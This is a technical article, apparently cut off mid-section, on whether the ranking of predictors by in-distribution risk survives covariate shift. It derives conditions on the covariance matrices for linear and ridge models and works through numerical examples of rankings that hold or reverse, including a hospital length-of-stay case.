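# In-distribution performance and out-of-distribution risk under covariate shift: when the ranking of predictors is preserved and when it reverses

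## What does it mean for two distributions to rank predictors the same way?

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a predictive model's inputs, or covariates, between training and use, while the relation between the inputs and the outcome stays the same. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) gives a standard example from medicine, in which a prediction rule built on one hospital's patients is used at another hospital with a different mix of patients. This is a covariate shift if patients of the same age, weight and history have the same prospects at both hospitals. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) uses the example of a spam filter, where users largely agree on what is spam but each receives a different stream of email.

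Developers usually train several models, compare their errors on data held back from training, and keep the best. The held-back data come from the first hospital, like the training data, so the comparison only measures performance there. It carries over to the second hospital only if the model that is better at the first is also better at the second. This requires less than good performance at the second hospital, since every model could do much worse there while their ranking stays the same. But the ranking can still change, even if the developer knows every model's error at the first hospital exactly.

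### The terms

The training distribution P and the shifted distribution Q are distributions over pairs (x, y), where x is the input and y is the outcome or label. Under covariate shift, P and Q have different distributions of x but the same distribution of y given x. In-distribution (ID) performance is measured on fresh data from P, and out-of-distribution (OOD) performance is measured on data from Q.

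The risk of a predictor, R_P or R_Q, is its expected error on P or Q. For a numerical outcome, the error is usually squared, so a model that misses a patient's length of stay by three days half the time and by one day the other half has a risk of 5. For a classifier, the risk is the share of wrong answers. The average error on held-back data is an unbiased estimate of R_P but, as Zhang and colleagues point out, generally not of R_Q.

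A predictor's excess risk, E_P or E_Q, is its risk minus the risk of the best possible predictor. Patients with identical records go home on different days, so even the best predictor of length of stay has some risk. If that risk is 4, the model above has an excess risk of 1.

The covariance matrix, Σ_P or Σ_Q, is the table of variances and covariances of the inputs. If age has variance 4, weight has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the matrix has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

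A linear model predicts xᵀβ, a weighted sum of the inputs with coefficients β. Ridge regression chooses β to minimise the squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, so a larger λ shrinks the coefficients towards zero. With one input of variance 1, a true coefficient of 1 and unlimited data, ridge regression gives an estimate of 1/(1+λ), so λ = 1 halves the coefficient. The ridge path is the set of predictors obtained by varying λ.

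The candidate family is the set of predictors being compared. It could be a ridge model fitted at fifty different penalties, or all the image classifiers on a leaderboard.

### Drop, order and line

Discussions of "robustness" often conflate three separate questions: how far performance falls, whether the predictors keep the same order, and whether ID and OOD scores lie on a straight line.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) shows that accuracy can fall substantially on a new test set while the ranking of models hardly changes. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image-classification benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by repeating the original collection and labelling steps as closely as they could, and then tested a decade's worth of classifiers on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by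 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss equalled about five years of progress in the field. The best model on the old CIFAR-10 test set dropped from 98.4% to 95.5% but was still the best, and a much weaker model, built on random features, dropped from 85.6% to 73.1% but stayed in 31st place. The published accuracies were therefore badly misleading as estimates of performance on the new test sets, but using them to choose a model would have lost almost no accuracy.

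The ranking can reverse even when average performance does not drop. Suppose two classifiers have risks of 0.10 and 0.12 on P, and of 0.12 and 0.10 on Q. Their average risk is 0.11 on both distributions, but the classifier that is better on P is worse on Q. A shift can also improve performance. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, note that a shift towards fewer ambiguous examples would affect most models in roughly the same way, in this case by helping them.

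Recht and colleagues found that accuracy on the new test set was close to a linear function of accuracy on the original one, with a slope of 1.69 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet. This was an early instance of what later work calls accuracy on the line. A close linear fit is more useful than a preserved ranking alone, because it also lets us predict the new accuracy. But a ranking can be preserved without a linear relationship. If R_Q were the square of R_P for every candidate, the points would lie on a curve and the ranking would be the same.

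If predictors scatter around the line, however, the line does not determine how two predictors with similar accuracy will rank. The top ImageNet model had 82.9% accuracy on the original images and the fourth-placed model had 82.5%. The fitted slope predicts that this gap of 0.4 points would become about 0.44 points on the new images. Both models scored 72.2% there, but the former leader came third and the fourth-placed model came first. With 10,000 test images, the 95% confidence intervals extend about one point either way, so the swap may be due only to which images were sampled.

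### Grades of agreement

In the strictest sense, P and Q rank predictors the same way if, for every pair in the candidate family, the predictor with lower risk on P also has lower risk on Q. If there are no ties, this monotonic relation means that R_Q is an increasing function of R_P over the family. A single reversal, meaning a pair in which one predictor is better on P and the other is better on Q, breaks the relation.

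A developer who will deploy only one model doesn't need the full rankings to match, as long as the best predictor on P is also the best on Q. Empirical papers tend to report a rank correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two lists agree in order. The weakest form of agreement is a rising linear trend with exceptions, which helps compare predictors whose performance differs widely but helps little when their performance is similar.

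Agreement on the winner and a high rank correlation do not imply each other. Take five candidates and two possible shifted distributions:

| Candidate | Rank on P | Rank on Q, first case | Rank on Q, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Spearman rank correlation with P | | 0.9 | 0 |

The choice made on P is wrong in the first case, where the correlation is 0.9, and right in the second, where the correlation is zero.

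Ranks also hide the price of a mistake. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, trained 48 small neural networks at a time on biological prediction tasks and correlated their losses on validation data with their losses on shifted data, a quantity they call rank transfer. It ranged from 0.44 to 0.77 on the molecular tasks and was -0.10 on a protein task called Hydrophobic Core. There the network that validation picked had a squared error of 22.92, against 20.58 for the best in the pool, so a nearly useless ranking cost about 11% in error. (That task trains on protein variants of below-median fitness and tests on fitter ones. Since fitness is the outcome, it is not a clean case of covariate shift.)

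### The answer depends on the family

Each of these grades depends on the family of candidates as well as the pair of distributions. Adding a candidate to the family can break a monotonic relation, though removing one never can. Nagarsekar and colleagues saw this dependence on another protein task, Amylase, where some of their networks had collapsed and gave nearly the same output for every input. Rank transfer was -0.75 with those networks in the pool and 0.01 on the same data after an audit removed them. The collapsed networks looked poor on validation data but ranked near the top under the shift, because hardly any candidate beat a constant prediction there.

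Two distributions can also rank predictors the same way within each of two families but differently once the families are combined. LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, report that different classes of estimators follow different monotonic relations. They trained several network architectures to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones on MNIST and tested them throughout training on ARDIS, a harder set of digits. The curve relating MNIST risk to ARDIS risk differed between architectures. Two predictors on the same rising curve keep their order, but predictors on different curves may not.

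Whether a ranking is preserved also depends on whether the candidates are learning algorithms or trained predictors. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different from it, and found that well-known architectures ranked identically on both. They trained each architecture from scratch on the new data, so they were ranking learning algorithms, of which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) counts six. A ranking of learning algorithms can stay the same from P to Q even when a ranking of predictors evaluated on both without retraining changes.

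A ranking of predictors that is preserved under one shift may not be preserved under another. *Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (2026) tested models that read capsule endoscopy video, training them on one source and evaluating them on external datasets. FocalNet-Base ranked eighth on the source dataset, Kvasir, but second on Galar, an external dataset. The model rankings on two of the evaluation sets agreed only weakly.

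### The excess-risk formula

For linear models the whole question reduces to two matrices. Suppose the outcome really is linear in the inputs, plus noise:

y = xᵀβ* + ε

Here β* holds the true coefficients and ε is label noise, with mean zero at every x. The linear model is then well-specified, meaning that the model class contains the true relation. A predictor with coefficients β makes the error

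y − xᵀβ = ε − xᵀ(β − β*)

Square this and average over P. The ε² term gives the noise variance σ². The cross term averages to zero, because ε has mean zero at every x. The remaining term is the square of xᵀ(β − β*), which is the same as (β − β*)ᵀ xxᵀ (β − β*), and averaging it puts the mean of xxᵀ in the middle. For inputs centred at zero, that mean is the covariance matrix. So

R_P(β) = (β − β*)ᵀ Σ_P (β − β*) + σ²

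The best possible predictor has β = β* and risk σ², and what is left over is the excess risk. Covariate shift leaves β* alone and changes only the matrix:

E_P(β) = (β − β*)ᵀ Σ_P (β − β*)

E_Q(β) = (β − β*)ᵀ Σ_Q (β − β*)

*Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same expression for the excess risk on the shifted distribution, up to a constant factor. The derivation does not depend on how β was obtained. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) also replaces Σ_P with Σ_Q, for predictors that fit their training data exactly, including the noise.

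The noise in fresh labels adds the same constant to every candidate's risk, so it cannot change the order. If some inputs have noisier outcomes than others, the constant can differ between P and Q, but it is still the same for all candidates. Noise in the training labels, however, affects which β the fit returns.

If the inputs are not centred, the mean of xxᵀ replaces the covariance matrix, so a change in average age matters as well as a change in its spread. The assumption that the model is well specified is harder to drop. When it holds, the true parameter also minimises the risk on Q, so *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) can compare every estimator with that parameter. If the true relation is not linear, the best linear predictor may differ between P and Q, leaving no common β* for the comparison.

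Suppose, for example, that the true coefficients of age and weight are both 1 and that the two inputs are uncorrelated. Model A has the correct age coefficient but a weight coefficient of 0.5. Model B has the correct weight coefficient but an age coefficient of 0.7. Under the formula, each model's excess risk is then the squared error in its wrong coefficient times the variance of that input.

| Excess risk | P: variances 4 and 1 | Q₁: variances 12 and 2 | Q₂: variances 1 and 4 |
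|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 0.36 | 1.08 | 0.09 |

Both models do worse on Q₁, where B's risk triples, but A stays ahead. On Q₂ the order reverses, and B does better than on its training distribution. The coefficient errors are the same in all three columns, and only the variances that multiply them differ. Adding noise with σ² = 1 raises the risks of A and B to 1.25 and 1.36 on P and to 2.00 and 1.09 on Q₂, which leaves both rankings unchanged.

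### Why the classical bounds do not settle the order

The best-known theory of learning under shift consists of inequalities. For classifiers, Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound that reads, in the notation used here,

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + J

for every classifier h in a class. The divergence d is twice the largest change, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, in how often the two disagree when the inputs come from Q instead of P, and unlabelled data are enough to estimate it. J is the smallest combined risk, R_P plus R_Q, that any single classifier in the class achieves. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes the general pattern as one term for the difference between the inputs and one for the difference between the labelling functions. Covariate shift removes the difference in labelling, but J can remain large if no classifier in the class does well on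 both distributions.

Now suppose that ½ d + J is 0.08, and that two classifiers have risks of 0.10 and 0.12 on P. The bound limits their risks on Q to 0.18 and 0.20. It adds the same amount to every classifier's risk, so the limits always have the same order as the risks on P. The true risks on Q could still be 0.17 and 0.06, which reverses the order. The argument also works with P and Q exchanged, so no classifier's risk can differ by more than 0.08 between P and Q. This guarantees the order only for pairs more than 0.16 apart on P, and developers mostly need help with candidates that are closer than that.

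A version that bounds the change in the difference between two predictors' risks is more relevant to ranking. An appendix to *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) defines the divergence this way and concludes that a small value roughly preserves the ranking. However, the definition compares the absolute values of the differences, so it registers no change when two classifiers with risks of 0.10 and 0.12 swap risks. With signed differences, if no pair's gap changes by more than D, every pair more than D apart on P keeps its order. This condition is still far from necessary. In the table above, the gap between A and B grows from 0.11 on P to 0.58 on Q₁, a change more than four times the original gap, and A stays ahead.

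LeJeune and colleagues observe that bounds of this kind have to hold for a whole class of target distributions. They instead look for the precise relation between one fixed P and one fixed Q. Tripuraneni and colleagues also give up generality, assuming Gaussian inputs and a linear signal with noise, so that they can compute the error on the shifted distribution exactly in the high-dimensional limit.

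## Which changes in covariance preserve every comparison between linear predictors?

In the age-and-weight example, the two models kept their ranking on Q₁ but reversed it on Q₂. Some shifts cannot reverse the ranking of any two linear predictors, and we can identify those shifts from the excess-risk formula alone.

Write e = β − β* for a predictor's coefficient error, so that E_P = eᵀΣ_P e and E_Q = eᵀΣ_Q e. Let the candidate family contain every linear predictor, whatever procedure produced it, so that e can be any vector. Assume for now that the inputs vary in every direction on P, so that only the perfect predictor has E_P = 0. Then every pair keeps its order if and only if

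Σ_Q = kΣ_P for some positive number k.

In other words, the shift has to multiply every variance and covariance by the same factor.

The "if" half holds because, when Σ_Q = kΣ_P, every predictor has E_Q = kE_P, and multiplying all the risks by the same positive number does not change their order.

The first step in proving the "only if" half is to show that if no pair of predictors reverses, predictors that tie on P must also tie on Q. Suppose instead that two error vectors e and f have the same positive excess risk on P, but e has lower excess risk on Q. Multiplying e by a number slightly above 1 raises its excess risk on P above f's. If the number is close enough to 1, its excess risk on Q is still below f's, so the ranking reverses.

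All error vectors with E_P = 1 therefore have the same E_Q, which we call k. Multiplying an error vector by t multiplies both excess risks by t², and every nonzero error vector is a multiple of one with E_P = 1, so E_Q = kE_P for every predictor. Two symmetric matrices that give the same eᵀΣe for every e are equal, so Σ_Q = kΣ_P.

The predictors with a given excess risk on P form an ellipsoid centred on β*. It is long in the directions where the inputs vary little, because a large coefficient error adds little risk there. The ellipsoids for Q have the same centre, and the theorem requires them to have the same proportions and orientation too. Otherwise an ellipsoid for P crosses several ellipsoids for Q, so some predictors with equal risk on P have different risks on Q.

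If the noise variance σ² is the same on both distributions, a proportional shift puts every linear predictor exactly on the line R_Q = kR_P + (1 − k)σ². Tripuraneni and colleagues study a looser condition, which they call a pure-scale shift, that requires proportionality only on average over directions with the same training variance. They also point out that error grows in proportion to the scale of the test covariance in linear regression, but not in the nonlinear random-feature models that are their main subject.

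Proportional shifts are rarer than they look, because most regression models have an intercept, which is the coefficient of an extra input that always equals 1. If candidates differ in their intercepts, the matrices must include this input and use the mean of xxᵀ instead of the covariance. The input's mean square is 1 on both P and Q, so k must be 1, and the shift must leave every mean, variance and covariance unchanged. For example, suppose the variance of a single centred input rises from 1 to 4. The excess risk of a model whose slope is off by 0.5 rises from 0.25 to 1, while that of a model whose intercept is off by 0.6 stays at 0.36, so their ranking reverses.

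### A reversal in two dimensions

Now let the two inputs exchange their variances, so that Σ_P = diag(1, 0.1) and Σ_Q = diag(0.1, 1). Take a new pair of predictors, each wrong in one coefficient:

| Predictor | Coefficient error | E_P | E_Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.10 | 1.00 |

B's risk is 2.5 times lower than A's on P but 40 times higher on Q. B's error is twice as large as A's, but it is in the coefficient of the input that hardly varies on P, so it adds little to B's risk there.

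On P, the errors with the same excess risk as B form an ellipse that extends 1 unit along the second axis and about 0.32 along the first, so a predictor with error (0.32, 0) ties with B. On Q, that predictor's excess risk is about 0.01, a hundredth of B's. No two predictors that tie on P can differ by a larger factor on Q.

### How large a lead is safe?

Most shifts are not proportional, but a large enough lead on P can still settle a comparison. Suppose that two positive constants c and C satisfy

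cΣ_P ⪯ Σ_Q ⪯ CΣ_P

The symbol ⪯ means that the inequality holds for vᵀΣv in every direction v. Since vᵀΣv is the variance of the weighted sum vᵀx, the tightest possible c and C are the smallest and largest values of the ratio

(variance of vᵀx on Q) / (variance of vᵀx on P)

over all directions v. Setting v equal to a predictor's coefficient error gives cE_P ≤ E_Q ≤ CE_P for that predictor. Now suppose that

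E_P(A) < (c/C) E_P(B)

Then E_Q(A) ≤ C·E_P(A) < c·E_P(B) ≤ E_Q(B), so A also beats B on Q.

The threshold depends only on the ratio c/C. When c = C, the shift is proportional and any lead is enough, which recovers the theorem. No weaker threshold works for arbitrary predictors. If A's error lies in the direction with ratio C and B's in the direction with ratio c, every inequality in the chain except the middle one becomes an equality, so A has lower risk than B on Q only if its lead on P passes the threshold.

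In the example above, the variance ratios are 0.1 and 10, so c/C is 0.01. The leader on P would need an excess risk 100 times smaller than its rival's to be certain of staying ahead, and B's was 2.5 times smaller. A milder shift requires a smaller lead. If no direction's variance changes by more than 10%, c/C is at least 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, so an excess risk 20% below the rival's is enough.

The age-and-weight example falls between these cases. From P to Q₁ the variance ratios are 3 and 2, so the threshold is 0.67. The leader's excess risk on P was 0.69 times its rival's, just above the threshold, yet the leader stayed ahead on Q₁. The condition is sufficient for a given pair but not necessary, because the threshold is set for the worst directions in which two predictors could err.

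"Every direction" includes combinations of inputs as well as the inputs themselves. Suppose two inputs each have variance 1 on both P and Q, but their correlation falls from 0.9 on P to 0.5 on Q. The variance of their sum then falls from 3.8 to 3, a ratio of 0.79, while the variance of their difference rises from 0.2 to 1, a ratio of 5. The leader on P now needs more than a sixfold lead to be guaranteed to stay ahead on Q.

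Developers measure risk, which includes the noise variance σ², rather than excess risk. The condition R_P(A) < (c/C) R_P(B) is also sufficient, because subtracting σ² from both risks moves their ratio further from 1. This condition is hard to satisfy when outcomes are noisy. In the age-and-weight example, adding σ² = 1 to both excess risks raises their ratio from 0.69 to 0.92.

Small in-distribution leads are also unreliable under shift outside linear regression. In *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers 540 times, saved 51 checkpoints in each run, and tested them on a held-out image domain. Among checkpoints within half a percentage point of their run's best accuracy on the training domains, the average rank correlation between that accuracy and accuracy on the held-out domain was -0.05, 0.14 and 0.07 on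 the three benchmarks. Sampling noise explains part of these low correlations, since validation sets cannot reliably order checkpoints that close together. The shifts also may not be pure covariate shifts.

The same paper gives an additive version of the two-constant guarantee, in which a model's OOD performance equals an increasing function of its ID performance, plus a residual specific to that model. Two models keep their ID order OOD when their function values differ by more than the largest difference between any two residuals. Computing the residuals requires labels from Q, whereas c and C depend only on the inputs and can in principle be determined from unlabelled data.

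### Directions missing from the training data

The guarantee fails if Q has variance in a direction where P has none, because the variance ratio in that direction is infinite and no finite C exists. Let Σ_P = diag(1, 0) and Σ_Q = diag(1, 1). A predictor with error (0, 3) has an excess risk of 0 on P and 9 on Q, while one with error (1, 0) has an excess risk of 1 on both. No lead on P, however large, guarantees a lower risk on Q, because a predictor with zero excess risk on P can have any error in the second coefficient.

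More training data would not help, because the sample here never contains any information about the second coefficient. Pathak and Ma (2024), in *On the design-dependent suboptimality of the Lasso*, note that without some assumption linking P and Q, no estimator can be consistent, that is, approach the true coefficients as the sample grows.

Liu, Li and colleagues prove a similar impossibility result for choosing between classifiers. Their proof takes an input on which two checkpoints disagree and constructs two possible targets, both concentrated on that input but with opposite labels. A selection rule that uses only the training domains behaves the same way for both targets, so it cannot always pick the better checkpoint. Under covariate shift, this construction works only for an input that P never produces, because P fixes how the label depends on the input everywhere else.

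The guarantee also fails in the opposite case, where P has variance in a direction in which Q has none, because c is then zero. A predictor that errs only in that direction can be arbitrarily bad on P and perfect on Q. The best candidate on P may still do well on Q in absolute terms, but it can lose to one that did very badly on P.

### What density-ratio conditions add

Most theory of covariate shift uses a condition on the density ratio q(x)/p(x), which measures how much more often an input occurs under Q than under P. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, call the ratio B-bounded if it never exceeds B. For any vector v, the average of (vᵀx)² over Q equals its average over P with weights q(x)/p(x), so a B-bounded ratio implies Σ_Q ⪯ BΣ_P, which means that C is at most B in the notation used here.

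An upper bound on q/p bounds C, which limits how large a predictor's error can become under the shift. Estimation theory requires that limit, but preserving a ranking also requires a positive c, because a rival's error may shrink under the shift. An upper bound on q/p does not guarantee a positive c. If q/p also never falls below some positive b, then c is at least b.

A simulation by Wang (2023), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Kernel Ridge Regression under Covariate Shift*, has both bounds. Inputs lie between 0 and 1. P puts five sixths of its mass on the left half and Q puts five sixths on the right, so the density ratio is 1/5 on the left and 5 on the right. The method, kernel ridge regression, is ridge regression on a large set of features computed from the input. Wang fitted three curves to 250 training points, using three penalties:

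| Excess risk | Small penalty | Medium penalty | Large penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.046 |
| Q | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.100 |

The density ratios guarantee that two predictors keep their order only if the better one's excess risk on P is less than 1/25 (4%) of the other's. The predictor with the medium penalty had 62% of the excess risk of the one with the small penalty, and their order reversed. It had 28% of the excess risk of the one with the large penalty, which is also well above 4%, but their order stayed the same.

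Density ratios can also greatly overstate the effect of a shift on linear models. Ma and colleagues give an example in which P is normal with variance 0.9 and Q is normal with variance 1. The density ratio grows without limit in the tails, so it has no finite bound B. But the variance ratio is only 1.11, and for models with one coefficient and no intercept, the shift is proportional and preserves every comparison.

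They therefore also consider a weaker condition, which bounds the average of (q/p)² over P by some V². They say this does not appear to give the same simple inequality between the covariance matrices, but it does bound C if the training inputs are not too heavy-tailed. For centred Gaussian inputs on P, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives C ≤ √3·V. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (Della Vecchia, De Vito and colleagues, 2025) uses a family of conditions that ranges from a bounded ratio to bounds on all its moments. These conditions also bound the ratio only from above.

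Some conditions apply directly to the matrix Σ_P^(-1/2) Σ_Q Σ_P^(-1/2), whose smallest and largest eigenvalues are the tightest c and C. Liu, Zhang and colleagues require this matrix to be at most a constant times Σ_P^r, where r sets how the limit on the variance ratio changes with training variance. A bounded density ratio corresponds to r = 0. With a negative r, the ratio may grow as the training variance shrinks. At r = −1/2, a direction with training variance 0.0001 may have a ratio a hundred times larger than a direction with variance 1. In models with many low-variance directions, c/C can then become so small that the pairwise guarantee is useless.

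Their other example with r = 0 is more useful for ranking. It consists of Gaussian distributions whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from P, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, is below a fixed limit. For centred Gaussians, this divergence is half the sum of ρ − 1 − log ρ over the eigenvalues ρ of the matrix above. Each term is large when ρ is large or close to zero, so limiting the divergence bounds both C and c. A divergence of at most 0.1 keeps every variance ratio between about 0.49 and 1.77. A predictor with less than 27% of another's excess risk on P is then certain to have lower excess risk on Q.

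### Restricting the candidates

No covariate shift preserves every comparison if the candidates include every function of the input, not just linear ones. One predictor can then err only on inputs that are rarer under Q than under P, and another only on inputs that are more common. By the argument about ties, preserving every comparison requires q/p to be constant. Both densities integrate to 1, so the constant is 1 and P and Q have the same input distribution.

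Any broader monotonic relation must therefore come from restricting the candidate predictors. If every candidate's coefficient error is a multiple t·e of one vector e, its excess risks on P and Q are t²·eᵀΣ_P e and t²·eᵀΣ_Q e, so the order survives every shift that leaves some variance in the direction of e. When Σ_Q is unrestricted, this condition is also necessary. If two error vectors are not multiples of each other, one shift can put nearly all the variance in a direction where only the first predictor errs, and another can put it where only the second does.

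Weaker limits on the family of predictors are enough to preserve the ranking if the shift is restricted too. When Σ_P and Σ_Q have the same eigenvectors, a predictor's excess risk on each distribution is the sum of its squared errors along those eigenvectors, weighted by that distribution's variances. If one predictor's squared error is no larger than another's along every eigenvector, it does no worse on either distribution, whatever the variances are. The ranking can therefore reverse only if each predictor has a smaller error than the other along at least one eigenvector.

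LeJeune and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by counting parameters. With Gaussian inputs, the risks of a linear model on P and Q depend on at most six numbers, which are the variances and covariances of the true and predicted signals on each distribution. A monotonic relation requires all of them to reduce to a single parameter, which takes assumptions about both the shift and how the models were trained. Ridge regression is a natural candidate because one penalty λ determines the errors in all directions.

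## Can more regularisation help on shifted data when training data are unlimited?

Developers usually add a ridge penalty to stop a model from fitting the noise in a small training set. With unlimited training data the noise averages out, and the only error left comes from shrinkage. A smaller penalty is then always better on P, and it is also always better on Q if the covariance matrices of P and Q have the same eigenvectors. If they do not, a larger penalty can lower the risk on Q while raising it on P.

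If we know P exactly, ridge regression chooses β to minimise E_P(β) + λ‖β‖², where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. Setting the gradient to zero gives

β_λ = (Σ_P + λI)⁻¹ Σ_P β*

so the coefficient error is β_λ − β* = −λ(Σ_P + λI)⁻¹β*, and the excess risk on Q is

E_Q = λ² β*ᵀ(Σ_P + λI)⁻¹ Σ_Q (Σ_P + λI)⁻¹β*

E_P is the same expression with Σ_P in the middle. In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) derive a more general formula for training sets of limited size. It reduces to this one as the number of examples per feature grows without limit.

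### Shared directions keep the order

Suppose Σ_P and Σ_Q have the same eigenvectors, with variances s_i on P and q_i on Q. The coefficient error along direction i is then −β_i*·λ/(s_i + λ), and

E_P = Σ_i s_i (λ/(s_i + λ))² β_i*²

E_Q = Σ_i q_i (λ/(s_i + λ))² β_i*²

If s_i is positive, λ/(s_i + λ) rises with λ. No term in either sum falls as λ rises, so the predictors on the ridge path keep the same ranking whatever the variances q_i are.

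This holds even for the earlier shift that exchanged the variances 1 and 0.1 and reversed the order of two unrelated predictors. With β* = (1, 1), the ridge path under that shift looks like this:

| λ | E_P | E_Q | E_Q / E_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0009 | 0.0083 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.251 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.851 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.924 | 1.063 | 1.2 |

Both columns rise together, but their ratio changes, so the points lie on a curve, not a line. A small penalty mostly shrinks the coefficient of the input that varies little on P but accounts for most of the variance on Q. The other coefficient starts to shrink only at larger penalties.

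If a direction has no variance on P, ridge regression sets its coefficient to zero at every positive λ, so that direction contributes q_iβ_i*² to E_Q whatever the value of λ. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, give a case with 120 inputs, 60 of which affect the outcome. When only 30 or 40 of the inputs varied in training, the error on the test distribution levelled off above zero however large the training set became. With shared directions, this floor is the same for every candidate and does not affect their ranking.

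### The cross term

LeJeune and colleagues study the case without shared directions. In their model, the inputs on P fill only a subspace (a lower-dimensional slice of the input space), and the inputs on Q fill a different one. Within each subspace the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, so Σ_P is the projection Π_P, which keeps the part of a vector inside P's subspace and deletes the rest. Π_P⊥ deletes that part and keeps the rest.

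The true coefficients split into a part that the training data can reveal, v = Π_Pβ*, and a part that they cannot, w = Π_P⊥β*. The ridge solution simplifies to

β_λ = αv, with α = 1/(1 + λ)

Write t = 1 − α for the fraction by which ridge regression shrinks the seen coefficients. It runs from 0 with no penalty to 1 with an infinite one. The coefficient error is −(tv + w), and therefore

E_P = t²‖v‖²

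E_Q = t² vᵀΣ_Q v + 2t vᵀΣ_Q w + wᵀΣ_Q w

On Q, the first term is the error from shrinking and the last is the error from unseen directions, which does not depend on λ. The middle one is the cross term. Its coefficient, written out in full, is

X = vᵀΣ_Q w = β*ᵀΠ_P Σ_Q Π_P⊥β*

LeJeune and colleagues prove that, along the ridge path, R_Q is a linear function of R_P, up to a constant, if and only if X = 0. R_P depends on λ only through t², so R_Q can be linear in R_P only if its cross term, which is proportional to t, is zero.

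The penalties can have the same ranking under P and Q even when the points (E_P, E_Q) don't lie on a line. The derivative of E_Q with respect to t is 2t·vᵀΣ_Q v + 2X, which is never negative on the path if X ≥ 0. The ranking is then preserved, although the points lie on a curve when X is positive. If X is negative, E_Q falls at first as the penalty rises from zero, while E_P rises. E_Q stops falling at t = −X / vᵀΣ_Q v. If that value is 1 or more, E_Q falls along the whole path, and every pair of penalties is ranked in the opposite order under P and Q.

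### A worked example

Suppose the length of a hospital stay depends on a patient's age and dose of a drug, both measured from their averages, with coefficients β* = (1, −0.8). The first hospital gives everyone the same dose, so its patients vary only in age. The second hospital gives older patients more of the drug, in exact proportion, so its inputs vary only along the direction (1, 1)/√2. Age and dose have the same effects at both hospitals, so this is a covariate shift.

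Ridge regression at the first hospital returns (α, 0). Leaving out label noise, R_P = (1 − α)². At the second hospital age and dose are always equal, so the true outcome is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 times age, and since age has variance 0.5 there,

R_Q = 0.5(0.2 − α)²

| λ | α | R_P | R_Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 1 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0 |
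| 9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.005 |
| infinite | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |

The predictor that is perfect at the first hospital has the highest risk in the table at the second, 16 times that of a model that ignores both inputs and always predicts the average. Up to λ = 4, each increase in the penalty raises the model's risk on P and lowers it on Q.

Shrinkage helps here because it offsets another error. The model gives dose a coefficient of zero, so it overestimates the stays of the second hospital's older patients, who take the most of a drug that shortens stays. Shrinking the age coefficient lowers those predictions. The penalty isn't designed to correct for the missing drug effect, and it helps only because the two errors have opposite signs on Q.

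If the drug lengthened stays, with a coefficient of +0.8, R_Q would be 0.5(1.8 − α)². Any shrinkage would then increase the error, and the penalties would rank the same under the shift as in distribution. A penalty of about −0.44, with the dose coefficient held at zero, would raise the age coefficient to 1.8 and reduce R_Q to zero. If the drug coefficient were −1.2, R_Q would instead be 0.5(α + 0.2)², and the ranking of every pair of penalties would reverse.

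The first hospital's records would be identical in all three cases. A developer there who also had unlabelled records from the second hospital would know Σ_Q and v, but not w, and could not work out the sign of X. The developer therefore could not find the best penalty for Q, λ = 4, without some outcomes from Q or outside knowledge of the drug.

For the developer, this resembles a change in the true coefficients, because training on P can recover at best v, while the right coefficients on Q are v + w. Patil and colleagues also analyse shifts in which the coefficients do change while the inputs keep their distribution. Their risk formula then gains a term of the same form as the cross term here, with the change in coefficients in place of w. The sign of that term likewise helps determine whether the best penalty is larger or smaller than on P.

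### Three conditions that remove the cross term

LeJeune and colleagues give three conditions, each of which is enough to put the ridge path on a line.

One is that either subspace contains the other. If Q's inputs lie in P's subspace, the unseen coefficients never affect an outcome on Q, so Σ_Q w = 0. If P's subspace lies in Q's, Q has variance in new directions, but Σ_Q leaves v unchanged and v is perpendicular to w, so vᵀΣ_Q w = 0. Both are cases of shared directions.

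The second half of that condition depends on Q having the same variance in every direction of its subspace. If the second hospital's age and dose each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, its inputs fill the whole plane, which contains the first hospital's line, yet X = −0.4. The best penalty for Q is then λ = 0.67, which lowers E_Q from 0.64 to 0.48. An input that is constant in training but correlated with another input at deployment is therefore enough for a reversal.

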